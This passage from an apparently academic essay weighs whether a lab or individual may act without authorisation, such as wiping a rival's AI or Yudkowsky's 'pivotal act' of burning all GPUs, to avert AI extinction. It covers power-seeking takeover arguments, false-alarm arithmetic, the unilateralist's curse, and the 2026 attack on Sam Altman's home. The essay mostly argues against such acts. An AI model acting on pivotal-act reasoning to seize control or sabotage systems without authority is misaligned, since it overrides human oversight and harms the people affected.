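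The third reason applies even when the people who act are right. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, one of the theorists Mittiga discusses, holds that nobody may exercise political power over equals unless each of them has an equal say in who holds it. On this view, even a perfect rescue leaves billions of people with a complaint, because someone they never chose made the most important decision of their lives. It is hard to see how this complaint could be strong enough to forbid the rescue. Extinction would end self-government permanently, so anyone who values self-government for its own sake has strong reason to want humanity to survive.

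Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes a future in which humanity survives and reaches advanced technology, but in an "irredeemably flawed" way. Permanent rule by whoever prevented the disaster might well be such a future. If so, an intervention that led to it should not count as a successful rescue, and the emergency argument cannot weigh an infinite loss against only a small procedural wrong. A laboratory that wipes one AI system and hands over its records leaves people free to decide what happens next. It would need a much stronger justification to then use its own AI to stop everyone else from ever building one, because that would take the decision away from them.

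Emergency medicine is a useful comparison. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger without consent, because waiting would be fatal and almost anyone would agree if asked. But if the patient is conscious and refuses, the surgeon normally may not operate, even if the patient will die without surgery.

The first part of this supports the break-in, because nearly everyone would consent to being saved from extinction and three weeks is too short to ask them. The part about refusal fits less well. A patient refuses only for himself, but a legislature that votes to let a lethal system run also decides for its opponents, for children and for the rest of the world. It is doubtful that any majority has that right, so a refusal cannot settle the matter as it does in a hospital. But legislators who vote to let the system run will usually have disbelieved the warning rather than chosen extinction,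 so the dispute is again about whether the warning is true.

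## Emergencies that are predicted rather than observed

A warning is harder to verify when it concerns something that has never happened. Lincoln knew that a mob had attacked Union troops in Baltimore, and anyone on the Cornish coast could see the oil from the *Torrey Canyon*. Someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has to act before it begins, so the case for acting depends on a forecast.

A situation can be an emergency because of harm that is only predicted. *Making Sense of ‘Public’ Emergencies* (Tanguay-Renaud, 2009) defines an emergency as a situation with a risk of significant harm and an urgent need to avert or reduce it. On this definition, a gas leak is an emergency before anything explodes. But engineers know from past gas leaks how dangerous they are, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could kill everyone.

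### Slate's paradox

Daniel Slate's paper *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* argues that older theories of crisis government base its legitimacy on a danger that the public saw. A government that acts on a forecast and succeeds prevents the danger from appearing, which removes the evidence that would have made its conduct legitimate. A government that tried and narrowly failed could more easily show that it had been right to try.

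The Year 2000 computer problem is a mild example. Companies and governments spent heavily on correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. They can at least compare countries that spent a lot with countries that spent little, which nobody could do for human extinction.

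The paradox is weaker when there can be evidence of a danger without the disaster happening. After a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist can tell whether it was malignant. The laboratory could similarly keep a sealed copy of the competitor's model and let independent researchers test whether it would have escaped. Keeping a copy would preserve part of the danger, but deleting every copy would destroy the best evidence that the deletion was necessary.

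Slate's own answer is a theory of how governments can legitimately act on foresight. He develops it from the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, which discusses how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Its rabbis are a natural source because they lived after a catastrophe of roughly that kind, the Roman destruction of Jerusalem in 70 CE, and asked what their predecessors should have done.

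*Kamtza and bar Kamtza*, a rabbinic story in the Posen Library, shows both the appeal and the difficulty of acting on foresight. A man who blames the sages for his humiliation at a feast tells the Roman emperor that the Jews are rebelling. The emperor sends a calf for sacrifice as a test, and the man blemishes it on the way so that Jewish law forbids the priests to offer it. The sages consider offering it anyway to keep the peace, but Rabbi Zechariah ben Avkolas objects that people will think blemished animals are acceptable. They then consider killing the informer, and Zechariah objects that people will think blemishing an offering carries the death penalty. They do neither, and war follows. Rabbi Yohanan later says that Zechariah's humility destroyed the Temple.

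The story supports acting on foresight, but the paradox still applies. Yohanan could blame Zechariah because everybody knew what had followed. If the priests had offered the calf and Rome had not attacked, their critics could have accused them of breaking the law for nothing. Yohanan also doesn't say whether Zechariah should have accepted the proposal to offer a blemished calf or the proposal to kill a man, which is a far greater wrong.

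The emergency principle in Jewish law is more useful. *Hora'at Sha'ah* (2001), an essay on the principle, explains that a court may temporarily suspend a religious law when following it would endanger the community. The twelfth-century jurist Maimonides compared such a court to a doctor who amputates a limb to save a patient. He held that the court must not make the suspension permanent and, if it had already used the power twice, should not rush to use it again.

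Under this principle, the authority to act comes from the court's office and from limits known beforehand. That authority doesn't depend on anyone seeing the disaster, so it avoids the part of Slate's paradox that concerns later approval. A modern legislature could do much the same by deciding in advance which warning signs would permit a government to shut down an AI system. The public could then ask whether those signs had been present, even if the catastrophe never came.

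The principle offers less support to the laboratory head, because a company is not a court. The nearest precedent for an individual is the prophet Elijah, who offered a sacrifice on Mount Carmel when the law allowed sacrifice only in Jerusalem, which the rabbis treated as an emergency measure. But Deuteronomy's test of a prophet is whether his predictions come true, and someone who forecasts extinction cannot pass that test while there is still time to prevent it. Even a court with proper authority can be wrong about the danger.

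### How often a warning would be wrong

Suppose a laboratory has a test for AI systems that are about to escape control and kill everyone. It applies the test to systems that look suspicious, of which 1 per cent are dangerous. The test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A positive result is then right only about 15 per cent of the time, though many people would guess about 90 per cent.

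Out of 10,000 suspicious systems, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, and the test flags 495 of those. That makes 585 alarms, of which only 90 are right, or about 15 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Most of the alarms are false because there are so many more harmless systems than dangerous ones. Even catching every dangerous system would therefore raise the share of positive results that are correct only from 15 to about 17 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. A second positive result, from a different test with the original error rates, would raise it from 15 to 77 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. If the same harmless behaviour triggered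 both tests, the second would add very little.

If the alarm has a 15 per cent chance of being correct, the emergency argument fails as stated. Its effectiveness premise requires that the act would *probably* avert extinction, but the alarm is probably false, so the act would probably avert nothing. That chance is also well short of the "certain and inevitable" peril that the International Court of Justice had in mind.

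The laboratory head could argue from expected value, since a 15 per cent chance is far higher than one in a million, but the calculation has to include the harm from false alarms. A laboratory that attacked after every alarm would attack 495 harmless systems to stop 90 dangerous ones, and each attack would risk provoking a war. With three weeks available, it would usually do better to use some of that time to run a second test or show the result to the competitor.

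For AI, even the inputs to this calculation are guesses. Researchers would need dangerous systems to measure how many a test catches. They can deliberately build models that misbehave, but these may be easier to catch than models that turn out dangerous by accident. The share of suspicious systems that are really dangerous is even harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it.

### When any one of several actors could act

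Several laboratories and governments might be able to carry out the same break-in, and each would judge for itself whether it was necessary. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this makes a harmful act more likely, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that the break-in would do more harm than good. Each of *N* actors estimates its value, and each estimate contains some random error. Let *p* be the chance that any given actor wrongly concludes that the break-in is worthwhile. That actor correctly holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all of the actors hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

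*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent, with five actors and 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent, with twenty. This is true even if nobody is selfish or biased towards action. The average estimate of the act's value may be accurate, but the most favourable estimate determines whether the act happens. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winning bidder is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth.

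The paper gives Australia's rabbits as one historical example. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, when the country had almost no wild ones. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for AI, because people at the leading laboratories read the same research and often move between companies. If five actors shared every error, the chance that someone acted wrongly would be 10 per cent, the same as for a single actor. The real figure is probably between 10 and 41 per cent.

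#### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The simplest way to follow it is to share data and reasoning, since other laboratories may know why the alarm is false. But explaining how a system could escape may be dangerous, and people often still disagree after hearing the same evidence.

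An actor who cannot consult anyone can still correct for the curse. Sensible bidders offer less than they think an item is worth, because winning suggests that everyone else valued it less. The laboratory head should likewise estimate the break-in's value given that everyone else who could do it has held back. In one four-actor version of the paper's model, an actor should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in the estimate.

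*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. This is fair, since someone who made the right correction would largely escape it. But among several laboratory heads, the one who makes no correction is the most likely to order the break-in.

People can also leave the decision to others while keeping their own opinion, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". They can defer to the law, hold a vote, or, if no vote is possible, act only if they think a majority would agree. In the simple example, where five actors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, a majority vote would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with a 41 per cent chance that at least one actor is wrong. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which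 joins genetic material from different sources, until a conference agreed on guidelines the following February.

It is less clear who should vote. A vote among those able to carry out the act would leave out anyone who thought it a bad idea and so never developed the means. In the break-in case, only organisations that had built tools for attacking networks would vote. The paper also considers giving a vote to everyone the act would affect. The risk of leaving out doubters is a further reason for the legitimacy constraint, since wider authorisation would include them.

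Deferring to national law does not solve the problem when the act crosses borders, because the country that judges the act most favourably is the most likely to permit it. The unilateralist's curse then applies to governments too.

#### Dissenters and vetoes

Lone dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on a concession in the 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. In their 2013 version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also worried that conformity could help groups that already have too much power, such as the bosses of a criminal cartel.

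The same worry applies to AI companies, which might all prefer to keep quiet about a danger they share. But Ellsberg's example supports disclosure more than sabotage, so a laboratory head who wanted to follow it would publish the warning. That would give other people evidence and let them decide what to do about it, instead of making the decision for them with a break-in.

The curse also applies in reverse, when any one actor can block a good act. In the paper's example from Norse myth, the dead god Baldr may return if everything weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. By the same arithmetic, if a good treaty needs the approval of five governments, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 41 per cent of the time. On the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

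This gives the emergency argument some support. A lawful worldwide halt to dangerous AI would need almost every leading country to agree, so one government that mistakenly refused could put everyone in danger. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to an institution only if universal deference to it would lift the curse, and a procedure that gives everyone a veto does not meet that condition. But under their principle, people should neither act alone nor block others alone. The principle might support a large coalition of states that acted despite one veto, but not a laboratory that acts alone because it cannot persuade anyone else.

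### How far the experts disagree

Any attempt to pool judgements about AI has to start from very different beliefs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which range from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun is a pioneer of the field, puts the chance at 20 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it above 95 per cent.

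These differences would determine how people reacted to an alarm. The table applies the test from the false-alarm example to four starting estimates. It treats each one as the chance that a particular suspicious system is dangerous, although the experts were estimating the risk from AI in general.

| Starting estimate | Source | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | LeCun | Below 0.2% |
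| 5% | Median researcher in a 2023 survey | 49% |
| 20% | Bengio | 82% |
| Above 95% | Yudkowsky | Above 99% |

LeCun and Yudkowsky could agree completely about the reliability of the test and still draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

The estimates are not very firm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 10 to 20 per cent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50 per cent. Some people count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control, and people also differ in their assumptions about how well institutions will respond. Averages can also mislead. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, which suggests that a minority gave much higher answers.

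*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent before the event and 70 per cent afterwards. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and their answers are weak evidence of the actual risk. But if one event can move an estimate this far, a laboratory head who has spent years among worried colleagues should be cautious about their own estimate.

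Specialists in AI safety are also a self-selected group. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who worry about AI's present harms but do not expect human-level AI soon are unlikely to attend such a summit.

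Timing is just as uncertain. The comments on that survey also cite forecasts from January 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Each gave a 10 per cent chance that it would come before his range and a 10 per cent chance that it would come after. These forecasts are a good reason to prepare now, because there is a real chance of an early date, but they cannot show that a particular system will escape in three weeks.

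Track records may eventually help show whose predictions to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that forecasts both AI's near-term progress and its effects by 2040. People can soon check the near-term forecasts, which will give some idea of whose judgement is reliable. But someone could predict AI's abilities accurately and still be wrong about whether it would kill anyone.

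#### The arguments behind the numbers

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading argument for catastrophe, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in six steps:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than flawed systems that look attractive to use.
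4. Some of the flawed systems will seek power over humans.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

If someone gives each of the six steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier steps hold, the chance of catastrophe is 26 per cent. At 95 per cent for each step it is 74 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is below 2 per cent. Moderate disagreements about the steps can therefore produce very large disagreements about the conclusion.

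Thorstad's main doubt is about power-seeking. Money helps people achieve most of their goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. For the argument to hold, an AI would have to care so little about humans that it would completely disempower them to achieve its goals. Thorstad argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show this.

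He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a system can explain correctly why an act is wrong and still do it. The main argument is better, but it shows only that the leading arguments for catastrophe are incomplete, and a danger can be large before anyone has proved it exists.

Other sceptics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but expect people to have several chances to stop it, such as declining to build it, keeping control of its power supply, refusing it access to weapons, or switching it off. If people could do this lawfully and in time, the premises of urgency and last resort would both fail. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that the chances that remain once a superintelligence exists are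 unreliable, because it could manipulate people and find its own resources. They accept that people will have important chances to intervene, but note disagreement about which ones matter most.

If the predictions are right, early intervention is safer, but it has to rest on weaker evidence. Legislatures also have the most time then, so there is less excuse for acting without them. Later the evidence improves, but it may no longer be possible to stop the system. The emergency argument holds only if there is a moment when the evidence is already good and the act would still work, but lawful help would come too late. There may be such a moment, but nobody can count on recognising it.

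### Halting AI and building it first

A forecast can also lead someone who fears a technology to help build it. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he first vowed to tell nobody, because he thought it threatened humanity. When war broke out, he feared Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues about his discovery, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, believing he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

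Rotblat had not stopped thinking that the bomb was dangerous. He changed course because of a forecast about a rival, and a laboratory head who fears superintelligence could do the same. All five premises of the emergency argument can support either course:

| Premise | Halting a rival's AI | Building AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The rival's system could kill everyone | The rival's system could kill everyone |
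| Urgency | It will escape before a court can act | The rival will finish before a regulator approves a safer system |
| Last resort | No authority can reach the rival | No treaty will restrain the rival |
| Effectiveness | Wiping the model removes the danger | A safer system will protect everyone |
| Override | The break-in needs no permission | The builder may skip a test or a licence |

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI doom encourages nations to race. Swoboda and colleagues answer that there is no evidence such talk caused the rise in hype and investment, and that the arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They may be right about the cause, but people already racing can still use the danger to justify going faster.

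Sincerity does not distinguish the two uses, since a builder and a saboteur may both believe what they say. Self-interest is not a much better test, because wiping a competitor's best model also brings a commercial advantage.

A clearer difference is that building first depends on one more forecast. A laboratory head who breaks in must be right that the competitor's system is dangerous and that wiping it would work. One who builds first must also be right that the laboratory's own system is safe, although it probably uses similar methods and has had less testing. Suppose the competitor's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction and the laboratory's has a 15 per cent chance. Winning the race reduces the risk by only five percentage points, provided the winner can then stop the competitor. If it can't, both systems will exist and, assuming the two risks are independent, the total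 risk is 32 per cent.

Halting AI and building it first also differ in what happens if the actor is wrong. A break-in prompted by a false alarm destroys something valuable that the competitor may be able to rebuild, but if the builder is wrong about its own system, there may be nobody left to correct the error. This favours halting AI over building it first, at least when the means of halting it are limited, since a missile strike that starts a nuclear war would be no easier to undo than the builder's error. Some plans for halting AI also depend on building it. Yudkowsky's pivotal act, for example, requires AI of roughly human generality, so anyone planning such an act would also need the builder's extra forecast.

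The unilateralist's curse applies to both. The company most willing to build first probably overestimates the safety of its own system, and the company most willing to attack probably overestimates the danger of its rival's. With enough companies, there may well be at least one of each.

A useful test is whether the actor would accept the same rule for itself. A laboratory that thinks all systems above a certain level are too dangerous could stop work on its own system when it wipes a competitor's, and let outsiders check that it has stopped. If it keeps building, it must believe that the competitor's system is dangerous in some way that its own is not, and outsiders could reasonably ask for evidence. Passing the test does not show that the forecast is right, since a government or activist with no AI of its own passes easily. But an actor that builds first cannot pass, because its plan requires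 exempting itself from the rule it applies to others.

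## The dispute over unauthorised acts to stop dangerous AI

Some people who fear extinction from AI think one developer may have to stop all the others by force. Others who share the fear think planning to do so would make extinction more likely. Since the two sides agree about the stakes, they argue mostly about whether unauthorised action is a last resort or whether someone could avert the danger with permission.

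### The case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky made the case for a pivotal act in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He first argued that the world could not simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If the strongest developers all held back, he argued, weaker ones would gain that ability later.

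Yudkowsky argued that building a safe but weak system would not help either. He compared such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. In his view, while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it for something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His usual example of such a "pivotal act" was to burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train large AI models. He said he did not advocate this, and used it as an example because every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for people to accept in public debate. He also said that it slightly overstated the power needed.

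Yudkowsky also argued that no weak pivotal act exists. Any system able to stop every other developer would have to be powerful, and a powerful system is dangerous unless its builders have made it safe. Most of *AGI Ruin* explains why nobody knows how to do that. By his account, then, a laboratory that attempted a pivotal act with the methods of 2022 would probably have killed everyone, which makes the effectiveness premise false.

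Yudkowsky's argument for last resort had an exception. He wrote that restraint would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he did not think the world was on course for that, but by 2026 he was promoting a treaty meant to achieve something close to it. Someone who had acted in 2022 on the grounds that no lawful route existed would have ruled out the route that Yudkowsky now thinks is the only one that could work.

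### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, criticised such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AGI laboratory should forcibly shut down the others. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that one of the other projects probably would if the world let them continue. But he did not think this meant that the first laboratory to build safe AGI should attack the rest.

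One of his objections concerns the years before the laboratory can act. It has to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Departing employees will reveal the plan, so competitors will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will race harder to develop the technology first. Once the laboratory has the technology, it will be under pressure to use it before anyone can intervene. In a later essay, Critch added that a chief executive might reasonably worry about employing people who would break the law for the greater good, since they might do the same to the company.

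These effects would occur even if the laboratory never attacked anyone. The emergency argument covers the act at the moment of crisis but leaves out the preparation it required. The laboratory head with three weeks to spare can break into a competitor's network only because somebody built the tool beforehand. If competitors knew about the tool, it may have helped cause the race.

Critch also thought the argument skipped a step. He argued that before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people can then help to regulate the technology. He thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers giving themselves that job.

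#### Replies in the comments

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, has frightening results that anyone can understand and no giant industry behind it, yet the world has not banned it. Wentworth also thought that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting governments to act together. In his view, aiming for a unilateral act made success at least a hundred times more likely, even allowing for how others would react. Critch replied that Wentworth was still analysing the act without considering the intentions that led up to it.

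Wentworth was right that the comparison matters, but he gave no evidence for the factor of a hundred. Another commenter soon objected that if a laboratory destroyed the world's GPUs, every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories. Wentworth accepted that the act would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new chips. The commenter concluded that the laboratory would practically have to become a world government.

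That conclusion seems too strong, since Wentworth suggested less violent possibilities, such as propaganda. But preventing replacement requires some form of lasting control, and necessity does not provide authority for that. The Israeli court's interrogation ruling treated necessity as a possible defence for one improvised act, but not as a source of standing power. Fiji's Court of Appeal held that necessity could justify ending a crisis, but not replacing a constitution. A pivotal act has to be permanent to work, so necessity would not justify it under the reasoning of either court.

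On another copy of Critch's essay, a commenter said the biggest disagreement was whether anyone could persuade institutions such as the United Nations to act. The commenter argued that people who favour unilateral acts generally assume nobody can, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another commenter, questioning a point Critch had conceded, suggested that a leading developer with safe AI might be able to protect people from other systems through vaccines, deterrence or better ways to settle conflicts, without first shutting those systems down. If so, a laboratory that could carry out a pivotal act would also have lawful options that nobody has today.

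A third commenter objected to Critch's phrase "legitimate global regulatory efforts", because people can call whatever they dislike illegitimate as a vague insult. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and changed the wording to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". The new phrase is clearer but covers less than the legitimacy constraint, because a group of willing governments and companies can consent to a plan without being accountable to the people it affects.

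#### A process instead of an act

Critch then proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed that humanity might need to change course sharply, but wanted many institutions to make the change in stages. His example was an "immune system" for AI, made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices able to shut down hardware that seemed to be running rogue systems. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed part of it. He expected the process to be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would not alarm everyone.

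Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

His questions are good, and dividing the work among many institutions does not answer them. Ten companies that secretly sabotage their competitors have no more authority than one. A process gains authority when each participant acts within its own jurisdiction, as a state does when it installs shutdown devices in its datacentres under its own law. Such a process also gives more people a chance to notice a mistake, which reduces the unilateralist's curse. But a country that refused to take part could still build the dangerous system.

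Another commenter feared that Critch's criticism would make people ashamed to discuss pivotal acts, so that if one proved necessary, they would rush into it without having thought it through. This concern supports debating such plans in public, where others can say no, but it doesn't justify a laboratory preparing one privately.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco, starting a small fire at an outside gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that, according to court documents, he was carrying a text about AI and "our impending extinction". In it he allegedly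 wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example.

Federal prosecutors charged him with firearm and explosives offences, and San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard (Barr, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, 2026). His lawyer called it "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026), and he pleaded not guilty in May (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If the defence is right about his condition, the attack is poor evidence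 of what a belief in extinction leads a clear-thinking person to do.

Groups that warn about extinction condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute said violence had no place in the conversation about AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted 34 messages in its online forum. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous.

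### Law and violence

Yudkowsky responded to the attack with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which argues that violence against individuals could not stop AI and that it differs from the force behind a law. In a well-run state, people know the rules and can avoid the force by following them. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the state will not shoot them for tax evasion. Legal force also comes from a few known sources, whereas individual violence can come from anyone, and its victims cannot learn how to avoid it.

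Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would collect the specialised chips in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. Altman would then need to fear government force only if he broke a ban he knew about in advance. As a precedent, Yudkowsky cites the agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported those agreements despite their hostility to each other, and no world dictatorship was required.

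One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence but denied that only states can provide it. Parliament justified fighting Charles I in the English Civil War by appealing to norms that the king had broken, and states often use force unpredictably. The correction is fair, but Parliament was a public body that stated its case openly and had much of the country behind it, so its example gives little support to a lone attacker or a company acting in secret.

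Yudkowsky's distinction also counts against his own 2022 example. If a laboratory burned the world's GPUs without warning, the owners would have had no rule to follow and no way to avoid the loss. He could reply that the example was never a proposal, or that his argument that violence does not work would not apply to an act that stopped every developer. The second reply would be correct, but his preference for lawful force would then carry little weight in the case where someone most wants to override it.

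Enforcing the treaty against countries outside it raises a further problem. In *TIME* in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and he would apply this even to a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea, after a clear warning and if diplomacy failed. The warning would make the force predictable but not lawful, because a treaty does not bind a state that never joined it. The attackers would still need one of the usual legal grounds for using force. Against such a state, Yudkowsky's case for lawful force could become another version of the emergency argument, though governments would make it publicly.

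#### Whether violence would backfire

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, written before the attack, argues that violence would make extinction more likely, a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's that it is futile. Governments and companies would easily win a physical conflict with safety campaigners. Frightened executives might rush to finish their systems, and laboratories could cite security to justify cancelling outside audits and silencing internal critics. China's government, whose cooperation any worldwide agreement would need, would probably refuse to deal with a movement it associated with violence. Politicians elsewhere would avoid campaigners too, leaving regulation to people who worry less about catastrophe.

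These are mostly predictions, and the essay offers little evidence for them. A commenter pointed out that people who support violence are unlikely to come forward and correct its mistakes. Another thought the public would see a violent faction as separate, as it does militant environmentalists and mainstream climate campaigners. The April attack suggests otherwise, at least in the short term. *Fortune* called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline for Lozano and Oyekanmi's report, and PauseAI had to account for messages he had posted over about two years. But Altman first responded by saying that fear about AI was justified and asking for calmer rhetoric, which is not how the essay predicts a threatened executive would react.

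Research on other movements partly supports Yudkowsky's essay. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often, especially in places with working police. One commenter on the essay, who had reviewed the literature on protest, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests do not work, 40 per cent confident that they backfire, and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones work. Others replied that successful movements tend to have their violence hidden or excused afterwards, as admirers of the American revolutionaries do, and that few scholars want to publish a paper showing that violence works. These objections weaken the statistical evidence, but they do not show that attacking one executive could stop an industry spread over several continents.

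### Whether belief in extinction removes every limit

Critics of the movement say that nothing restrains people who really believe extinction is nearly certain. Some of Yudkowsky's writing is open to this criticism. In *AGI Ruin* he said he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. His point was that researchers were far from meeting even that standard, but few moral theories outside strict consequentialism would let a company take such a risk with other people's lives.

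Yudkowsky's first answer is that a belief is not false just because someone could use it to argue for violence. This is correct, and it refutes critics who treat the dangerous implication as evidence that AI is safe, but it leaves open whether the belief would justify violence. His second answer is that certainty about the danger doesn't make a useless act useful. A parent who is sure that their child has terminal cancer gains nothing by killing puppies, because that does not cure cancer. He opposes any first use of nuclear weapons against a datacentre for the same reason, since a conventional missile would be enough.

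On this second answer, the limit depends on what works. A simple model shows how much. Let *a* be the chance that an unauthorised act prevents extinction, *b* the chance that lawful efforts succeed if nobody attempts the act, and *c* the chance that they still succeed after the act has failed. Attempting the act improves humanity's chance of survival only if

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* > *b*, or *a* > (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

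Suppose that a failed act always halves the chance of lawful success:

| Lawful success without the act | Lawful success after a failed act | Chance of working that the act would need |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Above 33% |
| 20% | 10% | Above 11% |
| 2% | 1% | Above 1% |

The last row matches an example in *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, which warns that violence might raise the chance of extinction from 98 to 99 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that increase would add 80 million expected deaths. But if someone already puts the chance of extinction at 98 per cent, they think it can rise by only two more points, so even a slim chance of success would outweigh the added risk. The critics are therefore right that despair about lawful routes weakens any limit on such acts that rests on consequences alone.

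An attack on one person still fails in every row, because its chance of stopping AI everywhere is practically zero. A pivotal act might not fail if somebody could make an AI safe enough to perform it. Only limits that do not depend on the odds could then rule it out, such as the rights of the people it would harm or their claim to a say in the decision. Yudkowsky mentions morality but argues almost entirely from futility, probably because he thinks desperate readers are more likely to listen to that. This is a sensible way to discourage an attack, but it does not challenge the override premise.

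### Lawful routes in late 2026

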